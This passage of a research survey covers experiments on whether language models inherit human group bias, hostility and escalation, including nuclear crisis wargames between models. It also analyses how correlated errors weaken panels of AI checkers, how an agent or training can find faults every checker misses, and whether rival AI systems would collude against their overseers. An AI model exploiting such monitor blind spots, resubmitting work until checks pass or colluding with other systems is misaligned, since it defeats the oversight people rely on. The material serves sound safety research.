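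Adding the term pushes the model towards hostility, subtracting it pushes the model away, and the number α sets the strength of the push. GPT-4o rated the replies for hostility on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.63 for the unchanged model, 4.44 when the researchers added the term and 1.40 when they subtracted it.

These ratings show that the direction can control hostile behaviour, since the prompt had not changed. They also show that the model was hardly hostile to outsiders without intervention. The researchers had found the direction by ordering the model to be hostile, so it may represent playing an aggressive character more than any wish to harm. The statements about threat also moved the model's activations along this direction, which connects the result to the behaviour in the town. But pushing the model along the directions for threat raised hostility only modestly.

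The choice of model limits how far the results apply to other systems. Abdurahman and colleagues picked Mistral because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed the hostility or refused to produce it in preliminary tests. The town therefore shows how hostility can develop in a model with light restraints, but not how often more heavily restrained models would become hostile.

### Whether models are recalling published experiments

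Psychology textbooks describe minimal-group experiments and their results. A model given a prompt with Group A, Group B and a table of points may therefore recognise the experiment and reproduce the famous result, as a student would in an exam.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised this objection about a different experiment, the naming game, in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. Randomly paired agents each choose a word from a list, and Flint Ashery and colleagues had reported that groups of models spontaneously developed shared conventions. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the models recognised the structure of the game and reproduced conventions from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli accept that such contamination is an important problem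 but deny that it explains their results.

The objection applies to some studies of group bias more than others. A base model that continues "We are" has almost nothing to recognise, so the objection casts fairly little doubt on Hu and colleagues' main result. It applies much more to the school experiment, because Wang and colleagues closely followed the original design from 1970. Chen argues that the reversed histories answer the objection, since a model reciting the textbook result would not favour outsiders after watching its own group do so. This does rule out recitation of that one result, but a model could also have learned from the extensive research on conformity that people copy their group.

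A test in an unfamiliar setting would help show whether agents that favour their own group are just recalling a particular experiment. Suppose two maintenance crews share a repair budget, and an agent on one crew must decide whose broken machine to fix first. If agents still favour their own crew when the other crew's machine is more urgent, they are probably not recalling an experiment. Rewording a known experiment would not be enough. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that even paraphrased or translated test questions in a model's training data can inflate its scores and get past the usual filters.

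No scenario can remove everything a model has learned about how people treat rivals, but the test doesn't need to, because that general knowledge is what the model would inherit. A model that favours its group only when it recognises an experiment has learned a fact about psychology, but if it also does so in the repair shop, it has learned something closer to a habit. Researchers would still need to compare it with the base model to find out whether the habit came from pre-training or post-training. If the model is fair in the repair shop, that would not prove its earlier favouritism was recall, since the new story might make the two groups less noticeable. To rule this out, researchers would need to make the situation less familiar while keeping the group boundary equally clear.

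### Taking sides without a fixed disposition

These experiments support the claim that models reproduce human side-taking. The best evidence is that base models show the bias and that it changed when Hu and colleagues altered the training data. The agent studies found the bias in choices as well as sentences, although the group label has much less effect when a choice requires the agent to give something up. The evidence for inherited hostility is weaker, because in the clearest cases researchers had told agents they were under threat or had altered a model's activations. Sharing out points is also not conflict as such, since the recipients had no plans for the agent to defeat. Crisis games, in which the players have opposed aims, can test conflict more directly.

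The evidence does not support a general disposition to conflict, which should persist when a task is reworded. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, the effect of experience on gpt-4.1-mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. The effect persisted across all four wordings in the nine stronger models, but their favouritism still depended on what the agents had seen. GPT-6 Astra treated both groups equally in its own games, then favoured its group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which others had done so.

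The closest thing to a fixed tendency in Chen's data is a tendency against favouritism. Claude Opus 5.5 readily copied a group that was generous to outsiders, but when it read about groups that favoured themselves, it favoured its own group by less than 1 point.

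## Experiments on escalation, retaliation and cooperation between models

Many crisis games reward the player who strikes first, so a model's first strike in one of these games is poor evidence that models inherit human conflict. It would be better evidence if models behaved as people do in the same game, especially if they made the same damaging mistakes.

### Games between simulated nations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, eight agents using the same model each governed an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Every day they chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated in some form, even when the game began without a conflict. But the descriptions of the nations gave some of them incompatible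 goals, so they had reasons to quarrel even when the game began peacefully.

One of the five, GPT-4-Base, was a base model. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, compared with at most 0.2% for the four post-trained models. This could mean that human writing teaches models to be violent and post-training restrains them, but base models also follow instructions poorly, and an agent picking at random from the 27 actions would choose each one about 4% of the time. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it", which suggests careless text completion more than a learned strategy.

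Rivera and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models learned to escalate from academic writing on international relations, which analyses escalation more than de-escalation. Their experiment had no human players, but they cite earlier war games in which people tended to be more cautious than the models. If that comparison holds, the models were not reproducing how people play.

A small change in instructions can greatly reduce this escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful start with a small model, Mistral-7B. Telling the agents to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness in word choice, cut it by 48%. A model at low temperature nearly always writes its most probable next word, so much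 of the original escalation must have come from less probable choices.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one small model, which is thin support for that conclusion, and did not measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their goals. The agents still escalated somewhat after either change.

### Nuclear crises between rival models

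In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each action but not the number Payne had assigned to it, which could be as high as 1,000. Sometimes an accident turned a nuclear-level action into a more severe one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

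At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached the threat of all-out nuclear attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
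| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse.

Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model took any of them in roughly 650 choices, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent retreat. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

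The rules favoured escalation, which makes these results less alarming than they look. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more severe action, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession usually meant losing territory. Every game also had a winner, so the leaders could not settle on the kind of division that makes peace attractive in Fearon's theory. The prompts also encouraged escalation. They described one of the two leaders as highly tolerant of risk, and some warned that the opportunity might not come again.

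Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of the other models. In games without a deadline, its highest action typically scored 175, a level of nuclear posturing, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, its highest action typically scored 900, and it won six of eight. Payne suggests that post-training had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change.

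Sharing the same weights did not always prevent nuclear use. When Claude played a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne ran only one such game per model, so these outcomes could partly reflect the scenario or chance.

No people played the game, so Payne compared the models with history and with theories of how leaders misjudge one another. Of the three models, only GPT-5.2 clearly made the common human error of expecting an opponent to be more restrained than it turns out to be. It underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average. Gemini overestimated its opponents by 55 points, and Claude's errors nearly cancelled out.

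The models' readiness to use nuclear weapons also differs from the historical record, because no state has used them in war since 1945. Payne offers several explanations, including that models lack the fear that restrains leaders, and that Cold War strategists often wrote about tactical nuclear weapons as usable. If the second explanation is right, the models have inherited what some people wrote about nuclear war rather than what leaders did. Researchers would need people to play under the same rules to find out whether the models were unusually aggressive, since human players might also launch nuclear weapons readily when no one can die.

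### More players, a known end and messages

A simpler game makes it easier to see which features of a situation lead to attacks. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini in 320 games, each played by copies of the same model. In each period, every agent either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game.

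The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values. The best outcome was attacking an agent that did nothing, followed by everyone doing nothing, then everyone attacking, and finally doing nothing while another agent attacked. Two agents played the basic version without knowing how long it would last. Chupilkin then changed one thing at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents the game would last exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. The table gives the share of games that ended in an attack. The figures for each model are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

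| Model | Basic version | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

A third agent made an attack more likely partly because one more agent could start it, but individual agents also attacked more often. Based on Chupilkin's counts of attackers, about 49% of agents attacked in the basic version and 62% in the version with three. GPT-5 wrote in a private note that attacking would avoid the worst outcome if any of the others attacked.

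Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect. Game theory predicts this by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last period to the first. In period 10, the last, an agent has no future cooperation to protect, so it should attack. Both agents can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in period 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. In 60 of the 80 games with a known end, an agent attacked immediately. The agents often worked through this argument in their notes, and Gemini mentioned backward induction by name.

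Models could have learned backward induction from economics textbooks. As in the experiments on group favouritism, they may have recognised a familiar problem and given the expected answer. They would then have learned from human writing without inheriting human quarrelsomeness, because people often cooperate in the early rounds of such games even though they know which round is the last.

Chupilkin argues that messages reduced attacks by letting agents build trust, but nearly all of the reduction must have come from telling the agents that they could communicate. Some messages do look like attempts to build trust, such as GPT-5's proposal that any agent planning to attack should announce it one round ahead, but no agent could read a message until the second period. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, and with messages, first-period attacks fell to 33. Perhaps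 the agents expected messages to make later cooperation easier, or the mention of messages may have made the game seem friendlier.

Chupilkin's experiment had no human comparison group, and within a single period the ranking always rewards an attack, so the frequent attacks provide little evidence that the models inherited human conflict. The difference between models is more informative. In the basic version, GPT-5 attacked in almost every game and Sonnet never did. All four models had learned from large amounts of human writing, so this training alone cannot explain why one attacked and another did not.

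### The prisoner's dilemma and retaliation

The prisoner's dilemma has the same order of outcomes as Chupilkin's game, but it usually continues after a hostile move, so researchers can see whether a player retaliates or forgives. In a version that researchers often give to models, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and they receive these points:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
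|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for each player | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for each player |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, but if both players defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. In a repeated game, a player can try to protect cooperation by punishing defection in later rounds.

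In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues studied how GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play such games. In one test, the other player was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the remaining nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection. Changing the order of the options, their names and the units of the payoffs made no difference.

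GPT-4's behaviour looks like a grudge, but it also earned more points than forgiveness would have. With the points in the table above, defecting against this program in all of the last nine rounds earns 45 points, while forgiving it immediately earns 27. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect only once, the model defected in every round, including the first, before it had been provoked.

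When the researchers told the model that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it became more forgiving and started cooperating again in the third round. People are also more forgiving when they know this. The payoffs alone do not explain the model's forgiveness, because the points had not changed and continued defection would still have earned more against this program. This is modest evidence that the model had learned a human norm, although the mention of mistakes may simply have hinted that it should forgive.

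GPT-4 did worse than people typically do in a coordination game. In the game, two players each gain if they make the same choice, but they prefer different choices, like a couple deciding between a football match and the ballet. People who play repeatedly often take turns. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a program that took turns, even though tests showed that it could predict the program's moves. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to write down a prediction before choosing. Its training text presumably included many descriptions of people taking turns, so a model can fail to follow a human habit that is common in its training text.

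### Models that cooperate more than people

Later models vary much more widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models played against one another and against programs with fixed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%.

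For comparison, Affonso cites earlier research in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemma games. In public-goods games, where each player decides how much money to put into a shared fund, people contributed 37.7% of what they had. The prisoner's dilemma comparison is rough because the models played repeated rounds and could respond to earlier moves. Still, some models were much less cooperative than others playing the same game.

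The last round allows a better comparison because the opponent has no later round in which to reward cooperation. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more often than that, at 57%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated less often than people do, never cooperating in the tenth and last round after doing so more than half the time in each of the first nine.

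Cooperation rates also changed between versions from the same developer. They rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. The decline at OpenAI partly reflects the choice of small models, because the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Even so, testers cannot safely assume that a model's successor will behave the same way.

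Affonso argues that each developer's training largely determines how cooperative its models are. This is plausible, because Anthropic's four larger Claude models each cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. But its two smaller Haiku models cooperated only about 40% of the time, so size seems to matter too. The study did not vary the training, so it could not show which part of a developer's training produces cooperation.

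### Anger in a dispute between buyer and seller

Only one of these experiments compared models closely with people in the same conflict. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) used 248 conversations in which people acted out a dispute over an online purchase. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The two had already insulted each other in public reviews, and they argued over a refund, the removal of the reviews and apologies. Either side could accept an offer or walk away.

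The researchers had each of four models act out 250 such disputes, with one copy as the buyer and another as the seller. They gave the models personalities and priorities in the same proportions as among the human participants. A separate program rated the anger in each message from 0 to 1. The models' anger scores in the table are the human average plus the reported difference.

| Participants | Average number of rounds | Disputes that ended with someone walking away | Average anger |
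|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 13% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 18% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 0.65 |

All four models expressed more anger than people did and argued for longer. Their anger also varied less between conversations, whereas some people became furious and others stayed calm. The story invited anger, but it cannot explain the difference on its own because people faced the same story.

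The models may have been playing a typical angry customer rather than reproducing the range of ways people respond. Their prompts could have encouraged this by describing each personality with 15 adjectives and adding "very" when a trait was strong. A person with the same trait might show little of it in a short argument about a jersey. The program that rated anger could also have rated the models' writing inaccurately, since that writing may be more explicit about feelings than the short messages people type.

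Claude expressed the most anger but never walked away. Its mix of threats, appeals to rules, concessions and other tactics was also the closest to that of people. Gemini expressed only slightly more anger than the GPT models, but more than half of its disputes ended without a deal. Angry language was therefore a poor predictor of which models would fail to settle, just as hateful language did not predict hostile acts in the simulated town.

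Kwon and colleagues show that models can reproduce parts of a human quarrel, but no model matched people on every measure. The human participants were also role-playing, and might have behaved differently if they had stood to lose a real refund or reputation.

### Models that are hostile in one game and peaceful in another

The crisis games suggest that models don't have a general disposition to conflict, because those that attack most in one game aren't consistently among the more hostile in others. Anthropic's Sonnet was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's experiment, while Claude Sonnet 4 threatened all-out nuclear attack more often than either rival in Payne's. GPT-5 attacked in nearly every one of Chupilkin's games, but GPT-5.2 was so restrained in Payne's games without a deadline that its opponents took advantage of it.

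These may have been different versions, and Affonso's results show that behavior can change a lot from one version to the next. But a single model's behavior can also change sharply, as when Sonnet went from no attacks to an attack in every game after Chupilkin told it how many periods there would be.

Affonso also compared the prisoner's dilemma with bargaining games, in which players demand shares of a sum of money. Models that cooperated more in the dilemma did not demand less when bargaining. A developer that chose a model because it cooperates in the dilemma could therefore still get one that bargains hard.

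## The arithmetic of checking with independent and correlated errors

Whether or not two reviewers quarrel, the value of the second depends on how often they make their mistakes on the same cases.

### The chance that two checkers miss the same fault

If two checkers each miss a fraction p of all faults and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss a given fault is p × p. With p = 0.1, that is 1%.

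To allow for shared mistakes, let X be 1 when the first checker misses a fault and 0 when it catches it, and let Y record the same for the second checker. Each has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The correlation between them, ρ, is their covariance divided by this variance:

ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives the chance of a joint miss:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

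If two checkers each miss 10% of faults (p = 0.1), the share of faults that both miss is 1% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, 1.9% when ρ = 0.1 and 5.5% when ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1 they miss the same 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. If one checker has already missed a fault, the other misses it with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is 55% at ρ = 0.5.

Correlation matters more as the checkers get better. If a developer cuts both miss rates from 10% to 1%, the joint miss rate of independent checkers falls a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. With ρ = 0.5, it falls only about elevenfold, from 5.5% to 0.505%.

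Checkers can share mistakes without communicating. Suppose 80% of faults are easy and neither checker ever misses them, while the other 20% are hard and each checker misses them half the time. Each checker then misses 10% of all faults. If their errors on any particular hard fault are independent, both miss it a quarter of the time, so both miss 5% of all faults. Across all faults, their errors still have a correlation of 0.44.

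Correlation can also be negative. At p = 0.1 it can go as low as −0.11, where the two checkers never miss the same fault. A developer who combines very different models hopes to lower the correlation toward that value.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for asking many judges comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. If each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the voters err independently, then a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% of the time in a group of nine.

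The theorem assumes that votes are independent, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, one vote gives no further information about another. Correlated errors violate this assumption. In the extreme case where all nine voters always give the same answer, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as any single voter.

Independence is hard to achieve even among people who never speak to each other. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors' votes all depend on a shared body of evidence, not directly on the truth. If the evidence points to the wrong verdict in 5% of cases, a jury that reads it faithfully cannot be right more than 95% of the time, whatever its size. AI reviewers have the same problem when they all work from one incomplete fault report, as some may have done in the Django study. Adding reviewers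 does not supply the requirement missing from the report.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the jury theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. Language models are a plausible example, since the text that teaches them correct answers can also teach different models the same errors.

### How many independent opinions an average contains

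Suppose n models each estimate how many hours a repair will take. If each estimate has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent models. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is 2.

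In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives an effective number of 2.18 independent judges.

The formula applies to averages, but these judges voted. The variance of an average depends only on the variance of each estimate and the correlation between pairs. The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how many voters go wrong at once, which pairwise correlation does not determine. The table shows three cases in which each of three checkers misses 10% of faults. In the last two rows, every pair has a correlation of 0.1, so the effective number is 2.5.

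| Pattern of misses | Exactly one misses | Exactly two miss | All three miss | A majority misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Every shared miss involves all three | 24.3% | 0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Every shared miss involves only two | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0% | 5.7% |

The majority is wrong three times as often in the last row as in the row above it, although the correlation is the same. In the middle row, it is wrong slightly less often than with independent checkers. An effective number of 2.18 is therefore a useful warning about a panel of judges, but it doesn't determine how often their majority will be wrong.

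Kohli also simulated the votes directly, which is better evidence. On one set of 1,000 questions, a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been correct about 94% of the time. The real panel's majority was correct 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was correct 71.8% of the time.

### Majority and veto rules

A group of checkers also needs a rule for turning their verdicts into a decision. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If any one of them can veto an action, a harmless action goes through only when none of the three flags it. If their errors are independent, that happens 0.95³, or 85.7%, of the time, so the rule stops 14.3% of harmless actions.

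The table compares the rules. The middle column uses the earlier example, in which 20% of harmful actions are hard and each checker misses those half the time.

| Rule | Harmful actions missed, independent errors | Harmful actions missed, some hard for all | Harmless actions stopped, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Any of three can stop an action | 0.1% | 2.5% | 14.3% |
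| Two of three must object | 2.8% | 10% | 0.7% |
| All three must object | 27.1% | 17.5% | 0.01% |

With independent errors, the majority rule improves on a single checker in both respects. When some actions are hard for every checker, the majority rule catches no more harmful actions than a single checker, because a majority of three misses a hard action half the time, just as a single checker does. The veto rule still reduces the miss rate to 2.5%, which is a quarter of the single-checker rate but 25 times the rate with independent errors.

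False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, the veto rule with independent errors stops nearly all of the harmful ones, but also about 14,250 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the stopped actions are harmful, so the people who review them may start approving them without looking. The false-alarm rate in the Django study was about 9%. At that rate, three independent reviewers with a veto would reject about 24% of correct patches.

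Correlation between false alarms reduces the number of harmless actions stopped. If all three checkers raise false alarms on the same actions, the veto rule stops only 5% of harmless actions. A developer would therefore like checkers whose misses are independent but whose false alarms coincide. The same similarity between models could easily make both kinds of error coincide, so reducing the combined rate of one may raise the other.

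### What agreement and disagreement prove

If a question has one correct answer and two systems give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong. This holds however similar the systems are, though the disagreement alone does not show where the error is. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the systems may both be right or have made the same mistake.

Suppose two systems each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, and 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, they agree on 91% of questions, and 6% of those answers are wrong. This correlation makes agreement less reliable and halves the rate of disagreement from 18% to 9%, leaving fewer warnings of possible errors. At ρ = 1 they never disagree, and an agreed answer is no more reliable than one system's answer.

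Agreement is usually still some evidence that an answer is right. Kohli's nine judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Kohli estimates that if the judges had erred independently, their unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time, rather than 9.1%. Answers were counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of the judges' errors may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

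Engineers have long built systems that act on disagreement. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways also ran two programs in Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. Both designs respond safely when the programs disagree, but neither can detect a mistake that both programs make.

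Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many cases and accepting every output on which the versions agreed. This would save a lot of work, because nobody would have to work out the correct answers, but it is reliable only if programmers rarely make identical mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether that is true.

### Independently written programs that failed together

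The experiment tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and the system uses the majority's output. The 27 programmers were students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. It failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

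The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Similar teaching doesn't explain the overlap well, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. In one case, programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

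Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations assuming independent errors overstate the reliability of N-version programming. They did not conclude that the method was useless, and they warned that their result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

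*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI. It gave the 1986 specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary if the triangle they form has an obtuse angle.

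Voting still reduced the average number of failures. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average. Voting did little about the shared faults. The worst 5% of single programs each failed at least 429 times, compared with at least 419 times for the worst 5% of groups.

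### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained how separately written programs could fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they define a function θ(x), the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. A programmer's work fails on a random input with probability p, the average of θ over the inputs that arise in use. If two programmers work separately, both programs fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives:

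P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance of θ replaces ρp(1 − p) in the formula for a joint miss. The variance is zero, and the programs fail independently, only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely. In the example with 80% easy faults and 20% hard ones, the variance is 0.04, which raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5%.

Rare failures can still be strongly dependent. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an invented case in which an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and the designers want a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if their failures were independent, but the system needs seventeen with the variation in difficulty that they assumed.

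Adding programs makes the vote worse on inputs that most programmers would get wrong, which is Condorcet's theorem in reverse. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority vote of three programs is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of nine is wrong 73% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which the overall failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises as more are added. They also doubt that any single correlation coefficient could describe a system, since the chance of programs failing together varies from one input to the next.

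Their result is an average over programmers drawn at random from one population. Two particular programs can do better than that average, and may even fail on separate inputs. Choosing models for their different weaknesses could therefore achieve more than just adding models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among three programs achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when all three came from one model, and 44% when they came from at least two.

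### When someone chooses the inputs

All these calculations assume that inputs arrive by chance. Someone who wants to get a harmful action past the checkers will look for inputs on which they all fail, and those inputs can have almost no effect on the average correlation.

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, except for 1 in 10,000 that all three always miss. The correlation between any two checkers' errors is about 0.001, so their errors look independent. On random harmful actions, all three fail about 0.11% of the time. An attacker who finds one of the actions they always miss can use it to get past all three every time. A tester who tries 1,000 random harmful actions has about a 90% chance of never seeing one.

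More random testing helps, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. A tester would need about three million cases without a joint failure even to show, with 95% confidence, that joint failures occur less than once in a million cases.

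There is some evidence that models fail together more often on unusual inputs. Nogueira and colleagues tested programs from twelve models on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Their score for overlapping failures, which is zero under independence, averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Much of this increase may come from the method, because the score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. Each problem had about 21 edge cases but 10 ordinary tests, and that difference alone would raise 2.04 to about 3.0. The study also didn't test attacks, in which someone searches for inputs that defeat every program.

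The system being checked can itself search for faults that the checkers miss. An agent that learns why a reviewer rejected its work can revise the work and submit it again. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of faults, there is a 1% chance that both will pass a given faulty submission, but a 63% chance that both will pass at least one of a hundred different faulty submissions. Training can have the same effect without any plan to deceive or collusion from the checkers, because a developer who rewards a model for passing the checks also rewards work whose faults the checkers overlook.

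A better test for such cases is to have people or models search for harmful actions that pass every checker, and to measure how long they take to find one. If an opponent has already found an action that passes three checkers, adding a fourth helps only if it catches that action.

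## The dispute over whether rival AI systems would restrain or join one another

Even if AI checkers make independent mistakes, they offer no protection when they notice misconduct and don't report it. Some writers would prevent this by making the systems rivals, so that each has a reason to expose the others. Critics reply that highly capable systems would do better by joining forces against the people who made them rivals.

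The argument for rival systems depends on five premises. The systems must have different aims. Each must be able to detect the others' misconduct and must gain by exposing it. People must be able to act on what a system reports, and the contest must not harm bystanders.

### Proposals for rivalry between AI systems

David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, relies most on rivalry to restrain AI systems. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he argues that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is making them compete in arenas with rules, such as courts and markets. He wants AI systems to form separate individuals of roughly equal strength, with rewards such as memory or processing power for denouncing peers that behave badly. Each system would have an identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, so that accusers could identify the culprit. People and other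 AI systems could refuse to deal with any system that lacked such an identity.

Brin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares setting AI systems against each other to the way people already use rival lawyers, and admits that the method has worked imperfectly. Rewarding systems with more processing power, as he proposes, would also make the winners stronger than their rivals and gradually undo the equality that the scheme requires.

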